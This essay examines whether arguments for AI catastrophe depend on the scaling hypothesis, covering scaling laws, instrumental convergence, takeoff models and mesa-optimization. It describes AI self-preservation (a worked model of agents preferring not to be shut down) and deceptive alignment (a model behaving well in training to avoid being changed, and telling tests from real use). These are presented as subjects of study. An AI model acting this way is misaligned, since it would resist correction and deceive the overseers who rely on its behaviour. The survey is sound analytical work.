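# Does the Case for AI Catastrophe Depend on the Scaling Hypothesis?

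## What the scaling hypothesis says and what the case for catastrophe says

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that larger versions of existing AI methods will be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. These methods train large neural networks on data and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes instead of having the network imitate examples. The best-known products are large language models (LLMs), which first learn to predict text and are then trained to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The case for AI catastrophe is a separate chain of claims that ends with AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

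People often accept or reject the scaling hypothesis and the case for catastrophe together. Many who doubt that bigger language models will ever become generally intelligent conclude that nobody needs to fear a catastrophe, while others share the doubt and are still very worried. To judge between these views, it helps to break both claims into parts, starting with the part of the scaling hypothesis that researchers have measured.

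### Scaling laws

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Its error, called the loss, is high when it assigned a low probability to the actual next token. A scaling law is an empirical pattern in which this error falls smoothly as compute (the amount of calculation), data and model size grow.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 1.5 billion, on anything from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. Where compute was the only thing in short supply, the loss followed a simple curve:

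$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute spent on training, and *C_c* is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. The loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so it falls dependably but slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or about 0.89, which is a drop of about 11 per cent. A hundred times the compute reduces the loss by about 21 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2 to the power 20, or roughly a million, times the compute.

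It can't hold forever. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the top of their range, but they note that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, has the floor built into the formula:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Only the error above the floor, *L*∞, shrinks as a power of compute. The same work treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because different experimental setups give different slopes.

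The practical advice that people drew from the curve has already changed once, though the regularity itself has held. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a different rule from the 2020 team's for dividing a compute budget between a larger network and more text. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traces the difference to the 2020 team's batch size, learning-rate schedule and way of counting parameters. Copying those choices produced a rule for model size close to the 2020 one.

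### From falling error to AGI

A curve like this supports the claim that error falls predictably. Concluding "AGI soon" from it requires two further claims, that scaling up existing methods is enough for AGI and that this will happen soon. It is easy to assume both without noticing.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, distinguishes whether scaling laws will continue to hold from whether the improvements they predict will be enough for general intelligence. It describes the relationship between measurable quantities, such as loss, and general intelligence as "unclear". That seems right, because the scaling-law formula has a term for compute but none for reasoning, planning or running a laboratory.

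Whether scaling is sufficient for AGI is also a separate question from when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues describe a camp of "paradigm shift advocates", who think that deep learning is a sound foundation but that scale alone won't be enough. Some of them still expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, within the lifetime of most people now alive, even though they reject the scaling hypothesis. Conversely, existing methods could be sufficient in principle, but only at a size nobody can afford.

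Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, gave the classic statement of the sufficiency claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). In May 2020 OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. It could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to. Branwen took this as evidence for what he called the strong scaling hypothesis, which says that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can just train ever larger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". In his view, more powerful networks would be scaled-up versions of weak ones, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains.

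Gwern argues that predicting text would produce intelligence because a model must learn progressively harder things to keep reducing its error. An untrained model needs 8 bits to predict a character. Learning letter frequencies reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning vocabulary and word associations reduces it to below 3. By around 2 bits, the sentences have started to make sense, and the remaining mistakes are rare and subtle. Choosing "he" or "she" at random, for example, adds less than 0.02 bits per character, though any human reader would notice the mistake immediately. People score around 0.7 bits on the same task. Gwern attributes the remaining gap to everything the model still lacks, including causal reasoning, common sense and an understanding of other people's schemes, and concludes that a model could close the gap only by acquiring these abilities.

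He admits that this never convinced him on its own and that it "feels too much like a magic trick". The training might need more text than exists, the model might have to be absurdly large, or it might keep learning surface facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 itself convinced him. Even then, when he extrapolated the curve to a thousand times more compute and got a fall in loss from about 1.73 to 1.24, he wrote "I don't know" in answer to his own question about what new capabilities that would bring.

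### Whether anything could prove it wrong

That answer is close to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024). Their weak version of the hypothesis is just the scaling law that test error falls as a power of compute. Anyone can refute it by training a larger model and finding that the error has stopped falling. Their strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge, abruptly and unpredictably, as the error falls. Nothing could refute this, they argue, because its proponents don't specify which abilities will appear or when. If an ability doesn't appear, proponents can always say that a larger model will have it. The weak version is refutable but "uninteresting" by itself, because nobody would care about test error if it were unrelated to what models can do.

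(The word "weak" causes some confusion here. Gwern used "weak scaling hypothesis" for what he took to be DeepMind's view at the time, that researchers must invent the right algorithms piece by piece and can then scale each piece. That is a claim about how to reach AGI and has little to do with loss curves.)

Measurement makes the problem worse. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that an apparently sudden jump in GPT models' arithmetic performance disappeared when they replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a measure that gives credit for near misses. Tests made for humans also may not measure the same thing in a machine. An IQ score means something for people because their results on many tasks correlate, but nobody has shown the same pattern for language models.

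The argument works against the strong version as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin define it, which includes unpredictability. It works less well against scaling advocates in general, because some of them name abilities in advance. In his 2020 essay, Gwern guessed that models would solve benchmarks such as WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by the time they reached ten trillion parameters. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he predicted that the largest vision models would resist adversarial examples (images altered to fool a network). He later marked that prediction "not yet proven". Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are asking for predictions like these, which can fail.

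The sufficiency claim has a related weakness. With no size or date attached, "Scaled-up existing methods will reach AGI" could be confirmed but never refuted. A limit, such as the largest training run that anyone could pay for by 2035, would make it testable, but would also make it partly a claim about timing. None of this is grounds for reassurance, because if nobody can tell which abilities arrive at which scale, nobody can promise that the dangerous ones are far off.

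### Which scaling, and how much else

In 2020 "scaling" mostly meant a bigger network and more text, but the word is now used more broadly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from model size alone. Post-training is whatever developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. A large part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a maths problem or a program, a checker marks the result, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Extra compute at the time of use lets a model work through many intermediate steps before answering. The 2020 curve covers neither, because it relates next-token error to the compute used in learning to predict text.

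"Scaling has stalled" and "scaling is working" can both be true at the same time if they refer to different kinds of scaling. In 2022, Gwern expected parameter counts to stop growing because of DeepMind's new rule, but he didn't give up the scaling hypothesis. Someone today might think that scaling up text prediction will bring little further improvement, but that scaling up reinforcement learning will bring much more. Someone else might think that reinforcement learning helps only with tasks that can be checked automatically, which would exclude most of what people do at work. Anyone who argues from "scaling will fail" to a conclusion about risk has to specify which kind of scaling will fail.

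Writers also disagree about how much invention the hypothesis allows. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a critical paper, criticizes a pure form, in which general intelligence is already latent in the statistics of a large enough dataset and a large enough model will extract it. Another critical paper, *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), defines the hypothesis to allow "architectural refinements". The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records substantial disagreement over an even looser version, in which developers scale up training resources and also refine and combine existing techniques.

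Defining the scaling hypothesis more loosely makes it more likely to be true, but it then rules out less. The loosest versions are close to the claim that deep learning research will eventually succeed, which many self-described scaling sceptics also believe.

### The case for catastrophe in five steps

The case for catastrophe comes in many forms. The ones that run through an AI acting against its makers' intentions mostly need five things to be true:

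1. People can build AGI.
2. Somebody will build it within a stated time, such as the next ten years or this century.
3. The AGI is likely to be misaligned, which means that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.
4. A misaligned AGI can gain decisive power, enough that people can no longer overrule it.
5. People fail to correct it in time.

The possibility step is the least controversial, since human brains show that physical systems can have general intelligence. The timing step needs a date, because "eventually" and "by 2035" require very different evidence. Misalignment is a real concern because developers reward a neural network's behaviour and hope that the aims behind it are the right ones, rather than programming those aims directly. The power step usually relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will share subgoals such as staying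 in operation and gaining resources. The last step depends as much on people and institutions as on machines, because somebody has to notice the problem and be able and willing to act.

The chain ends in something close to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". Based on evidence from before December 2025, the report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. This affects the correction step, because evaluators can't fix a dangerous ability they never see.

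AI could also lead to catastrophe in other ways. For example, a person who uses AI to design a pathogen may need neither AGI nor a misaligned system, so anyone who doubts scaling would have to address that danger separately.

The scaling hypothesis is not one of the five steps. The possibility step requires only that some method work, whether or not it is scaling. The hypothesis matters most obviously for timing, since people who think we already have the method will expect AGI sooner than people who think it still has to be invented. It may also matter for the later steps, because how developers build an AI could affect how hard it is to align and how suddenly it gains power.

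### Three ways to depend on scaling

The claim that the case for catastrophe "depends on" scaling could mean any of three things, and refuting the scaling hypothesis would weaken the case differently under each.

People who say the case for catastrophe depends on the scaling hypothesis may mean that scaling is one of its premises. For example, someone might argue that bigger language models will become AGI by 2030 and that nobody will know how to align language models by then, so the world will be in danger by 2030. Without the first premise, the conclusion no longer follows. It might still be true, but it would need another argument.

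They may mean that the scaling hypothesis makes a premise more likely, in which case the risk is lower if the hypothesis is false, but not zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AGI by 2045 is 80 per cent if scaling suffices and 40 per cent if it doesn't, and that once AGI exists there is a 10 per cent chance that misalignment, decisive power and failure to correct all follow. The risk is then 8 per cent with scaling and 4 per cent without. To get it near zero, a sceptic has to show that no other route can produce AGI in that period, or that AGI reached by another route would be safe. This calculation also uses the same 10 per cent in both cases, but the later steps may not be equally likely. A slower route leaves more time for safety work, and systems built by an unfamiliar method could be easier or harder to align.

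Or they may mean that scaling makes the problem urgent and shapes the research agenda. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, put AGI within one to four years, and they treat this possibility as "an argument for urgency". Belief in scaling also affects what safety researchers study. If AGI will be developed from today's language models, experiments on those models are relevant to it. If it won't, some of that work may not carry over, but there is more time to redo it. In this sense, the failure of scaling would change the timeline and the choice of experiments, but could leave the risk over a whole century about the same.

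The inference from "language models won't get there" to "there is nothing to fear" works only if every serious argument for catastrophe assumes the scaling hypothesis.

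## Arguments written before 2020 and what they assumed about how AI would be built

The best-known arguments for AI catastrophe are older than the modern scaling hypothesis. I. J. Good, Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had all published the texts that people still argue over before 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues measured their scaling curves and Gwern wrote his essay. But a writer can rely on an idea that nobody has named yet, so the dates matter less than how each of them thought people would build AI, when they expected it, and how fast they thought it would improve afterwards.

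### Method, date and speed in five texts

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, came closest to believing in scaling. In a contribution to *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought people could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. In 2020, Gwern expressed much the same idea when he compared human brains to scaled-up primate brains.

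Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the twentieth century. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". He expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. It would largely learn the meanings of words by itself if its designers chose the right parameters and connected it properly to its senses and limbs.

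Good was wrong about the date, but his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on the date or on the machine using a neural network. Its premises are that a machine outdoes people at all intellectual work and that designing machines is part of that work. Good allowed that the first ultraintelligent machine might not contain a neural network. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It doesn't predict catastrophe, and it mentions the danger mainly in a proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

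In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He meant this to include everything from neural networks to theorem provers, which are programs that derive conclusions by formal logic. The claim is this general partly because he defined AI to cover only systems that have goals and act on them. He did not say when such systems would be built.

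Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described AI as an optimization process, something that steers the world towards particular outcomes and need not resemble a human mind. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he gave no date for the arrival of advanced AI, but he thought that an AI able to rewrite itself might become more intelligent extremely quickly. He considered neural networks too opaque for building a safe AI and wanted designers to understand what they were making.

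A draft circulated by Yudkowsky (2006) criticized a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to build AI on reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky compared the proposal to a story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that was supposed to recognize camouflaged tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Hibbard (2006) objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm. To Hibbard, reinforcement learning was a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, as Yudkowsky's own discussions of AI goals did. The two disagreed about whether such a failure came from one kind of network or from goal-seeking machines in general, and people still do.

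Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considered more routes to superintelligence than anyone else. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) covers AI software, the emulation of a scanned human brain on a computer, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better-organized networks of people and machines. He wrote in the preface that his argument did not require a breakthrough to be near, though he thought superintelligence somewhat likely this century. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online study guide to the book, summarizes his history of AI, in which neural networks and genetic algorithms took over from symbol manipulation by around the 1990s. His argument did not require either of these newer methods to succeed. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* also leaves the method open, listing neural networks that imitate the brain, approximations to a formal model of perfect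 intelligence, and a "seed AI" that improves itself.

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, doubted that scale would be enough. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he wrote that running a bad algorithm on a faster computer only produces the wrong answer sooner. He listed several conceptual breakthroughs he thought were still missing, including a real understanding of language and the ability to plan at many levels of detail. He cautiously guessed that human-level AI was about eighty years away. He was worried anyway, because researchers build machines to optimize fixed objectives. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a capable enough machine will sacrifice it. Language models have since made part of his list look dated, but that affects when the problem arrives and doesn't solve it.

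### Why these writers could leave the method open

Two claims let the later authors argue about machines whose workings nobody could describe.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a planning program might predict the results of possible actions, score each result, and choose the action with the best score. A programmer could replace the scoring rule without changing the part that makes predictions, and the program would then pursue a different goal with the same skill. So we can't assume that a machine would share our goals just because it is very intelligent.

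The orthogonality thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple system can't hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that wanted to become stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A more serious objection is that greater intelligence might bring better moral reasoning. The usual reply is that a machine could work out what is right without caring about it, as some people do. But the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Training produces a network's skills and goals together, and we can't infer from the thesis which goals it is likely to produce.

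The next step in the argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with different goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same subgoals. Omohundro illustrated it with a chess-playing machine. The machine has a reason to stay on, because it can't win games while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would improve its play, and to prevent anyone from giving it a different goal, because it would then play less chess. The same reasons apply to a machine that proves theorems or makes paperclips, and none of them requires hostility or a survival instinct.

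Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects that an algorithm's goal has no meaning outside the space it searches. An ordinary chess program searches board positions and has no way to represent its off switch, so it can't plan to stop anyone from using it. The objection is correct, and it means that Omohundro's argument doesn't apply to most software. His argument needs a system that can reason about the wider world, including people and its own hardware. Builders of a general-purpose AI would presumably want it to do that, but this is an assumption about what they will build.

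### A small shutdown problem

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then bring about any one of three others. If the values it places on the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the one it values most. Three of the four require staying on, so an agent that chooses the outcome it values most will stay on three times in four.

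It makes no difference whether the agent runs a neural network, a theorem prover or some algorithm that nobody has invented, provided that it finds the best option. With *n* outcomes available after staying on, the probability is:

$$P(\text{staying on is best}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With 99 such outcomes, the chance is 99 per cent. A more capable agent can usually bring about more outcomes, so the incentive to stay on grows with capability, however the agent acquired it. Alex Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in work first circulated in 2019.

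But developers don't draw an AI's goals at random. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except that training has fixed the value of shutting down at 0.9. Staying on is then best only if at least one of the other three outcomes is worth more than 0.9, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If training fixes the value of shutting down at 0.99, the probability falls to about 3 per cent. The probability also depends on how we divide up the possible outcomes. If we count the three outcomes of staying on as one, and the value of shutting down is random too, it is 50 per cent.

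The example shows that a preference for staying on needs no special explanation, because a wide range of goals would produce it. But an agent with that preference might do nothing worse than finish its work. The example includes no people who want to switch the agent off, and no way for it to harm them. Finding out whether a real system has the preference requires knowing what its training did, so the method used to build it matters for that question.

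### The assumption that AI will be an agent

These writers didn't specify an algorithm, but they still made assumptions about what people would build. Omohundro, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell were mostly worried about an agent, a system that chooses its actions to pursue a reasonably stable goal over a long period. Some versions of the argument also require the goal to survive extensive rewriting of the system. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, connects the danger to an intelligence explosion, and a machine whose goal changed with every improvement wouldn't pursue any one goal throughout.

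Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He noted that AI research already consists of many limited jobs, such as preparing data, designing networks, training them and testing the results, which companies can automate one at a time. Each automated service would do a bounded task with a bounded budget, return its result and stop. In Drexler's view, general intelligence would be a property of the whole industry, whose services could together produce a new service for almost any purpose. That includes better AI research, so progress could become very fast without any single machine having long-term goals.

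He accepted that people could also build dangerous agents. But he argued that nobody has to build one to get the benefits of advanced AI, and that good services could help people defend against any that others build.

Gwern had already made the best reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it. In a fast-moving market or a cyberattack, whoever lets the machine act directly has an advantage. Agents may also be better at learning, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations are worth the time. So even if Drexler's services are safer, competition could push companies away from them. Many jobs are also hard to divide into services. The person running a company, for example, has to keep track of its goals from year to year, and so would a machine that took over the job.

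Drexler was right that agency is a design choice and does not come automatically with intelligence. But I find Gwern's account of the incentives more convincing than his, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that systems were getting better at working autonomously.

This dispute does not depend on scale. A language model that answers one question and stops resembles one of Drexler's services, but the same model becomes an agent when someone runs it in a loop with tools and a long task.

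### The assumption of rapid self-improvement

Speed mattered to these arguments because if one system goes from human level to far beyond it in a week, its makers have little time to notice and correct a mistake, and no rival has time to catch up. People disputed this scenario from the start. The economist Robin Hanson debated it online with Yudkowsky in late 2008, and expected progress to be spread across many competing groups. Yudkowsky later said that how much growth would come from using intelligence to create more intelligence was an open problem.

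Bostrom gave the most detailed case for speed. He defined the rate of improvement as the design effort going into a system (its "optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it (its "recalcitrance"). Suppose that outside researchers supply a constant effort *c*, that the system adds effort equal to its own intelligence *I*, and that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Then:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I$$

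With outside effort alone, intelligence would double every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the historical doubling of computer hardware about every two years, plus advances in software. Start the clock when the system is contributing as much as the outsiders. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of:

$$\frac{I(t)}{I(0)} = \frac{2^{t/18}}{2 - 2^{t/18}}$$

The model gives a doubling in 7.5 months, a thousandfold increase just before month 18, and infinity at month 18. It shows how feedback could turn steady progress into explosive growth, though nobody expects literal infinity.

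In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) challenges these growth assumptions. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence but questions why it would then far surpass it. He argues that claims of extraordinary growth need extraordinary evidence, and that research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit growth, because if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times faster. Physical limits are another constraint, since transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad also cites a 1960 model of world population in which hyperbolic growth, the same kind as in Bostrom's equation,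 led to an infinite population by 2026.

Thorstad's most specific complaint is about Moore's law. Bostrom assumes that hardware kept doubling under roughly constant research effort, but that effort rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance.

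The eighteenfold rise in effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, so the effort needed for each additional transistor still fell by a factor of about 165,000. When the rise in effort is included, the feedback term in Bostrom's equation grows as *I* to the power 1.8 instead of *I* squared, and the model still produces an intelligence explosion. This result assumes that intelligence rises in proportion to hardware. There is no explosion if intelligence rises more slowly than about the fifth root of hardware, as it would if each doubling of hardware added a fixed amount of intelligence. Thorstad's other evidence suggests roughly that pattern.

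That evidence depends on the choice of scale, though. In chess, every 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Nobody knows whether skill at designing AI behaves more like the rating or the odds, so neither Bostrom nor Thorstad can settle the question with hardware trends. Thorstad is still right that whoever predicts the explosion bears the burden of proof, and bottlenecks are a problem for that prediction on any scale.

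Someone can accept scaling and still disagree with Bostrom. Thorstad counts scaling laws as evidence for his own view, because a power law between inputs and error is far from hyperbolic growth, and because a shortage of one input can limit the gains from the others.

If scaling fails, the transition could even be more sudden. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes a "computing overhang", in which computers keep getting cheaper while the right algorithm remains very hard to find. By the time somebody finds it, there is enough hardware to run human-level AI in great quantities. This argument works best if existing methods are not enough, since people who could reach AGI by adding hardware would do so gradually, as the hardware arrived.

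Thorstad thinks the case for catastrophe would face three extra difficulties without an intelligence explosion. Slower progress gives rivals and governments time to react, less powerful systems may be unable to destroy or permanently disempower humanity, and a more distant danger is less urgent. He compares safety research on today's systems to safety research on the logic-based expert systems of the past, which might be of little use for deep learning. The best reply is that large numbers of human-level systems, working quickly and with access to money and infrastructure, might be enough to cause a catastrophe if people had come to depend on them. This reply makes a weaker claim about growth in intelligence, but it needs a detailed account of how the systems would gain power, and the older texts mostly relied on the explosion to explain that.

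### When existing methods entered the argument

By the mid-2010s, deep learning was doing well enough that some researchers stopped treating how AI would be built as an open question. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that seeing the brain as one general learning system rather than a collection of specialized modules changes which route to AGI looks likely, how much AGI would differ from people, and therefore what the safety problems are.

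*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, dealt directly with machine learning. It used the example of a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody penalized it for doing so, or close its eyes if its reward depended on seeing no mess. The robot's supervisors can't check every action, it has to explore without doing anything disastrous, and it may go wrong in a building unlike the ones it trained in. These problems can arise without AGI or an intelligence explosion, and the paper deliberately avoided extreme scenarios. It described ways that systems people could already build might be misaligned, but left open whether such systems would ever become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

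In *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), Paul Christiano asked what would follow if existing methods were enough to build AGI. He used "prosaic AGI" for AGI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. For instance, a large neural network might reproduce quick human judgements, and reinforcement learning might train it to combine them, with the help of a memory, into longer reasoning. He thought this was possible but didn't claim it was certain.

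Christiano argued for working on prosaic alignment because, if existing methods led to AGI, it might come soon, and building it might teach researchers nothing that made alignment easier. Researchers could also start immediately, since they already had the methods to study. His essay therefore relies on something close to the scaling hypothesis, but only as a conditional premise for choosing what to research. Someone who rejects that premise has one less reason to prioritize prosaic alignment, but still has to answer Russell's argument about fixed objectives.

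*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, distinguishes the objective that training rewards from the objective that the resulting model pursues, if it pursues one. The paper compares training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people want food, sex and friendship, and many use contraception. Training could likewise produce what the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, a model that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own that happened to correlate with high reward during training.

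The worst case is a model that behaves well during training to avoid being changed. Suppose it wants A, its developers reward B, and it understands that they will change it if it pursues A now. If it cares about the future and expects training to end, its best plan is to do B until then and A afterwards. The developers would see perfect behaviour throughout training. Hubinger and colleagues didn't claim that this must happen. It requires a model that plans, has a goal that extends beyond the current task, and knows enough about its own training to follow this strategy.

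This account of misalignment is much more specific than Omohundro's, and it does depend on how the AI is built. If people wrote an AI's goals by hand, this problem wouldn't arise, though Russell's would. But it applies to systems whose goals come from training, whether or not larger versions of today's networks are enough for AGI. A new architecture that learned in a similar way could have the same problem.

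The table compares the texts with the five steps of the case for catastrophe. Steps in bold depend on the scaling hypothesis or something close to it.

| Text | People can build AGI | By a stated time | It is misaligned | It gains decisive power | People fail to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Yes, probably with a neural network | Probably before 2000 | Possible if the machine is not docile | Intelligence explosion | Not argued |
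| Omohundro, 2008 | Assumed, by any method | No date | Harmful drives unless designers counteract them | Seeks resources; decisive power not argued | Careful design could prevent harm |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Yes, by any method | No date | Designers misunderstand what they built | Rapid self-improvement | Too little time |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes, by several routes | Somewhat likely this century | Orthogonality and instrumental convergence | Fast or moderately fast takeoff | Probably only one chance |
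| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Not argued | No date | Faulty rewards and limited supervision | Not argued | Supervisors can't check everything |
| Christiano, 2016 | **Yes, if existing methods suffice** | **Possibly soon, on the same condition** | Nobody yet knows how to align it | Not argued | Possibly little time to prepare |
| Russell, 2019 | Yes, after new breakthroughs | Perhaps eighty years | Fixed objectives leave things out | Greater intelligence, with or without an explosion | The machine has a reason to resist |
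| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Assumed, by machine learning | No date | Training produces the wrong goal | Not argued | The model may hide its goal |

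## Arguments written since GPT-3 and what they use scaling for

After GPT-3, people who feared an AI catastrophe no longer had to argue about a machine of unknown design. They could point to a particular kind of network and to a curve along which it was improving. In what they have written since, scaling does up to four jobs:

- It makes the date of AGI look near.
- It suggests that the dangerous system will resemble today's models, so researchers can study the danger now.
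- It seems to explain why nobody will understand the system, since developers train these models instead of designing them.
- It lets capabilities arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe.

### A near date

In a footnote to his 2020 essay, Gwern tried to estimate when a model would predict text as well as a person, though he called the extrapolation irresponsible. He guessed that GPT-3's prediction error was about twice a person's, and calculated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute if the scaling curve held. If the largest training runs kept doubling their compute every 3.4 months, one would reach that amount around 2027. If developers instead waited for costs to fall, a run priced at $10 trillion in 2020 would cost about $1 billion in 2038.

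Most of this estimate depends on a guess about how well people predict text. Gwern put human error at 0.86 on the scale where GPT-3 scored 1.73. If human error is 1.0 instead, the same formula gives a requirement of only about 95,000 times GPT-3's compute, and the date when that training run becomes cheap moves six years earlier.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made a much fuller forecast in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought it plausible that by 2027 models would do the work of an AI researcher, and wrote that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". He measures growth in effective compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An algorithm that gets the same performance from a tenth of the computation adds one order of magnitude, just as using ten times as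 much computation does.

| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| More efficient algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and argues that another jump of that size should produce a model that outperforms people with doctorates. He calls a third source of progress "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as letting it reason step by step, operate a computer, or work on one problem for the equivalent of months.

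The straight lines on Aschenbrenner's graph mostly measure inputs. Benchmark scores had risen along with those inputs, but no trend on the graph shows that five more orders of magnitude would produce an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner infers this by comparing models to schoolchildren, and he admits that comparing models with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". Unhobbling isn't scaling in the 2020 sense, because somebody has to invent each improvement. Recent gains from post-training show that he was right that unhobbling would matter.

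He was also unusually clear that a shortage of training text could prove him wrong. Developers were running out. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, a large scrape of the web held only about 30 trillion once duplicates were removed, and repeating text stops helping after about 16 passes. He wrote that models would plateau without a new way to learn from limited data. He expected the labs to find one but saw "a very real chance" that they wouldn't.

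If they don't, his date moves by decades. He thinks that spending on a single computing cluster will reach the most an economy can bear by about 2030, and that if the current burst of growth doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, AGI "might be a long way out". By his figures, once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, at 2 per cent a year, a tenfold increase takes 116 years. Moore's law at its best delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade, so another five orders of magnitude from hardware alone would take 33 to 50 years. Better algorithms would shorten that, but nobody knows by how much.

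Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 depends on scaling, including unhobbling. In later chapters he reasons from that forecast to a race with China and a government takeover of AGI research, so the urgency of those chapters depends on scaling too. His claim that nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people doesn't depend on when such systems arrive, so it would be unaffected if the scaling premise were removed.

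### Today's models as a preview

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, criticized most earlier writers for arguing in abstractions and asked whether the old worries applied to networks trained with current methods. They assumed that developers would build AGI by training one large network to predict data, then adjusting it with reinforcement learning based on human ratings.

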